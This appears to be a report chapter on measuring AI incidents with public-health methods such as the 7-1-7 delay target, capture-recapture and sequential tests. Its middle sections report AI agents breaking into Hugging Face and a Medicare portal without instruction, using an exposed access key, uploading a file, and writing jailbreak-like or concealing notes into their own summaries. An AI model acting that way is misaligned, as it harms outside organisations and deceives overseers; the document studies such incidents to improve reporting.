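Differences in what countries report can reflect how well each one looks for cases. By July 2024, 142 countries and territories had reported new psychoactive substances to the UN's drug advisory. Fifteen countries had identified more than 300 substances each, while 93 had reported fewer than 50, according to UNODC's *Early Warning Advisory Toxicology Highlights* (2024). Some of the difference is probably real, because drug markets vary, but a country with few forensic laboratories will report few substances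 even if people there use many.

The toxicology data are even more uneven. Laboratories in only five countries supplied the post-mortem cases in the 2024 report, and 88 per cent of those cases came from North America. The number of post-mortem cases had risen since the previous report, but UNODC attributed this mainly to more submissions from North America, so the rise does not show that deaths increased.

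AI incident records that draw on news in a few languages are likely to have a similar bias. Suppose criminals commit 200 AI-assisted frauds a year in each of two countries. Newspapers in country A cover 20 of them, all in languages the database searches. Newspapers in country B cover ten, but only four in one of those languages. The database will show five times as many frauds in A as in B, even though both countries had the same number.

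The bias would also distort the measure of how methods spread. A method that criminals first used in country B might enter the record only when it reached A, and so seem to have started there. Adding languages to the search would recover six of B's frauds but not the 190 that no newspaper covered. To find those, the bulletin would need a contact in B with access to police or bank records, like the national focal points of the EU drug system. Until it had one, its staff should publish the languages and sources they searched for each country and avoid ranking countries by number of incidents.

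### Two delays in 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have public timelines detailed enough to measure how long reports took. In both, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during internal tests, although nobody had told them to. Neither was misuse by a person, but reports of misuse pass through the same steps and could stall in the same places.

OpenAI's agents found working credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and were running code on its servers by the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. OpenAI's own security alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and that the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

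In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these exchanges were.

The Australian case took much longer. According to the government's account in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an agent gained access on 18 June to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Documents a minister later released to parliament put the access at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. An international record should state the time zone, because mixing time zones can add a day to the calculated delay.

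OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review of its agents' activity and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken warning would have wasted the agency's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional notice in August and corrected it later.

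OpenAI sent its email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A list of emergency contacts in each country would have cost little and might have prevented most of that delay.

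### The 7-1-7 target

Public health has a standard for delays like these, the 7-1-7 target. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the responsible health authority, and seven more to complete the early response. Frieden and colleagues proposed the target in 2021, and WHO has since included it in its general programme of work, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of the target's use in Thailand.

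For AI, notification could mean telling the affected organisation. The comparison below uses Australian dates for the Medicare case and 10 July as the starting date for the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Interval | Target | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to detection by anyone | 7 days | At most 6 days, by Hugging Face | Up to 54 days, by OpenAI |
| From start to detection by OpenAI | None | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
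| From OpenAI's detection to its notice | 1 day | 2 days | At least 29 days |

The Hugging Face case meets the detection target only because the victim was monitoring its own systems. The Medicare case misses both targets by a wide margin.

The table has no row for the response because nobody has agreed on what an early response to an AI incident should include. The health target lists seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the communities at risk. A list for AI misuse might include saving the logs, blocking the method, testing whether it works on other models and warning their developers.

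Health authorities often miss the 7-1-7 target too. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

| Step | Events that met the target | Median time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 22 of 41 (54%) | 6 days | 157 days |
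| Notification | 29 of 41 (71%) | 0 days | 24 days |
| Early response | 20 of 41 (49%) | 8 days | 72 days |
| All three | 11 of 41 (27%) | | |

Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever met all three targets, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did. The countries chose the events, partly for the quality of the records, so the percentages may not represent outbreaks in general.

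Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had delayed them. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, which accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles the officials named. Most detection problems arose in clinics and communities, not in national offices. The equivalent for AI misuse would be a bank clerk who does not suspect that the voice a customer took for a grandson's might be cloned. Training front-line staff could therefore improve detection more than building a better international database.

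Delay statistics are biased because they include only incidents that somebody eventually found. If OpenAI had not done its review, the Medicare case would have no delay to measure, and the average delay for known incidents would be shorter. A bulletin should publish its delay statistics with an estimate of how many incidents it has missed.

### OpenAI's disclosure system

OpenAI has set itself deadlines for publication. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from 16 September 2026, allows any employee to flag a case in which a model behaved in an unintended way. Safety and alignment teams then assign the case to one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe:

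- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, within 12 business days;
- cases that need a larger investigation, generally because they are complex and involve third parties.

Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that the last track has no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have belonged on that track, and the Medicare case probably would have too. So the cases that people in other countries most need to hear about have no deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes an investigation, but it has not promised to.

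The company released six earlier, unreported incidents with the framework. Press accounts give enough dates to measure the delay for three of them.

| Incident | Occurred | Found | Time from discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 114 days |
| A model used an exposed access key without permission | 15 May 2026 | 25 May 2026 | 114 days |
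| A model wrote jailbreak-like instructions into its own task summaries | 18 July 2026 | 9 August 2026 | 38 days |

OpenAI took about seven months to find the file upload, ten days to find the use of the key and 22 days to find the altered summaries. The new deadlines should shorten the times in the last column, but they do not affect how long discovery takes. The discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* show that OpenAI found at least three of the six incidents on the same day, 25 May, which suggests that they came from a single search. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would therefore show a sudden outbreak that day, while a chart by date of occurrence would not.

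OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. One of them does include rates. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that models told themselves to hide mistakes or similar behaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent while training GPT-6 Astra. If the monitoring was equally sensitive both times, the behaviour became about one-eighth as common, a change that a count of incidents alone could not have shown.

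The framework deals with models that misbehave, so it would not clearly cover a criminal who uses a jailbreak. Other companies also have long delays like OpenAI's. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates how many cases are missing from every list. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

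Two lists of incidents can take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A contains 120 incidents from one year, list B contains 80 from the same year, and 30 appear on both.

1. List A includes 30 of the 80 incidents on list B, or 37.5 per cent.
2. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should also include about 37.5 per cent of the total.
3. The total is therefore about 120 ÷ 0.375, or 320.

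The same calculation in one line is:

estimated total = incidents on A × incidents on B ÷ incidents on both = 120 × 80 ÷ 30 = 320

Together the lists contain 120 + 80 − 30 = 170 different incidents, so about 150 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate rough. A standard formula gives a 95 per cent range of about 240 to 400 incidents in total, so between 70 and 230 would be missing.

The capture-recapture method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Two databases that rely on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose there are 320 incidents, but the press covers only 160 of them. List A includes 120 of the 160, and list B, drawn independently from the same stories, includes 80. Since list B has half of the covered incidents, it will on average include half of those on list A, or 60. The estimate is then 120 × 80 ÷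 60 = 160, which is half the true total.

That figure is a good estimate of the incidents that reached the newspapers. It leaves out the other 160, because neither list could have included them. Together the lists contain 140 different incidents. Because the lists overlap so much, their operators might conclude that they had missed only 20 incidents, when they had missed 180.

Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between the OECD's news monitor and the AI Incident Database could give too low a figure, because both depend heavily on press reports and so tend to include the same incidents. Comparing lists with different origins, such as developers' records and police files, would be better, but it can cause the opposite error. If developers mostly catch attempts that fail and police mostly see frauds that succeed, few incidents will appear on both lists, and the estimate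 will be too high. With a third list, statisticians can test for some of the ways the lists depend on each other and adjust the estimate.

Poor matching also raises the estimate. If staff miss ten of the 30 matches, the apparent overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises from 320 to 480. This could easily happen with jailbreaks, because the police may have a victim's name and a date while the developer has only an account number and a prompt. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same case definition. A bulletin should publish a range and state its assumptions. A very large overlap between two news-based lists is a reason for suspicion.

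### Finding excess harm in a stream of reports

Even incomplete reports can show that a system is harming some people more than others, but only if someone looks at them together. Many reporting systems do not deliberately combine their reports, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that these systems appear to have had limited impact beyond the reports themselves.

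Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a statistical test for this purpose. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use a system:

1. The database's operators list the groups they want to check, such as age groups, and find out what share of users each one makes up.
2. They choose a factor, β (beta), by which a group must be over-represented to cause concern.
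3. After each new report, they update the evidence that each group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users.
4. If the evidence for a group passes a set threshold, they flag that group.

Checking after every report would normally produce many false alarms, since each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold. Dai and colleagues set the threshold high enough that the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group stays below a chosen level, however long the reports continue. The operators can act as soon as a group crosses the threshold, without waiting for a year's data.

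The researchers tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They used the reports in the order a US database received them in 2021, and checked 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, one version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies later confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, a database's operators would have needed some other warning to choose myocarditis for testing.

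A group may be over-represented in the reports only because it reports harm more readily than others. The test therefore assumes a limit on how large that difference could be. If a group files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average, its risk is at least β ÷ b times the average.

Suppose Portuguese speakers make up 5 per cent of a chatbot's users, and the test establishes that they account for at least 15 per cent of fraud reports, so β is 3. If they are at most twice as likely as other users to report fraud, their risk is at least 1.5 times the average (3 ÷ 2). If a television programme in Portugal had just told viewers how to complain, Portuguese speakers might be four times as likely to report it. The lower limit would then be 0.75 (3 ÷ 4), and the reports would no longer be evidence of excess risk.

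A low reporting rate does not by itself invalidate the result. If only one in 100 fraud victims in every group reports the fraud, each group's share of the reports stays the same, though the test would take longer to reach a conclusion.

The test also requires the operators to know who uses the system. A chatbot's developer has that information but might not share it, and nobody has it for stolen model weights. Dai and colleagues designed the test for reports of individual experiences with one particular system, and they explicitly exclude catalogues of notable accidents, which is what most AI incident databases are. The test also doesn't estimate how many incidents are missing. If a chatbot exposed all its users to the same high risk of fraud, no group would stand out.

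### Ways to narrow the gap

Protecting people who report incidents helps when someone knows about an event but is afraid to reveal it. OpenAI's framework lets employees appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against disclosure, but the final decision stays within the company. Employees would have another route if an outside office accepted confidential reports and the law prohibited retaliation. Independent researchers need protection too, since they may break a developer's terms of use by finding a jailbreak. A single employee or researcher often sees only part of an event, so the office would also need the power to ask the company for its logs.

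No-blame reporting schemes for near misses can bring in warnings before anyone is harmed. The OpenAI team that saw unauthorised messages in late May could have filed such a report six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The main objection is that a company might use the scheme to avoid responsibility for harm it later caused. Lawmakers could limit this by protecting only prompt reports and by not extending that protection to the underlying logs, which a victim could still obtain through a court. Participation is uncertain, as the contrast between NASA's aviation and railway schemes shows.

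Mandatory reporting applies even to companies that would rather not report, but it cannot reveal incidents that nobody has noticed. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known about the Medicare access by 15 August instead of 10 September. The delay of up to 54 days before discovery would not have changed. A strict reporting duty could even lengthen that delay by discouraging companies from searching their logs, since they have to report only what they find. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by also requiring regular searches.

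Companies could also report when they find no incidents. A monthly report of zero takes little work to prepare and lets a bulletin's staff enter a 0 instead of leaving the month blank, but it is useful only if it describes the search. Suppose reviewers carefully check a random sample of 3,000 conversations and find no jailbreaks. By a common statistical rule, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. If the company handles ten million conversations a month, there could still be almost 10,000 jailbreaks.

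Companies could test their jailbreak detectors by planting known examples. If staff hide 100 old jailbreaks among the conversations and the detector finds 80, it probably also catches about 80 per cent of similar real ones. A report of 40 real jailbreaks would then suggest that about 50 had occurred. This estimate would be too low if criminals were using newer methods that the detector missed more often, so staff should also plant some recently discovered jailbreaks that the detector has not yet been updated to catch.
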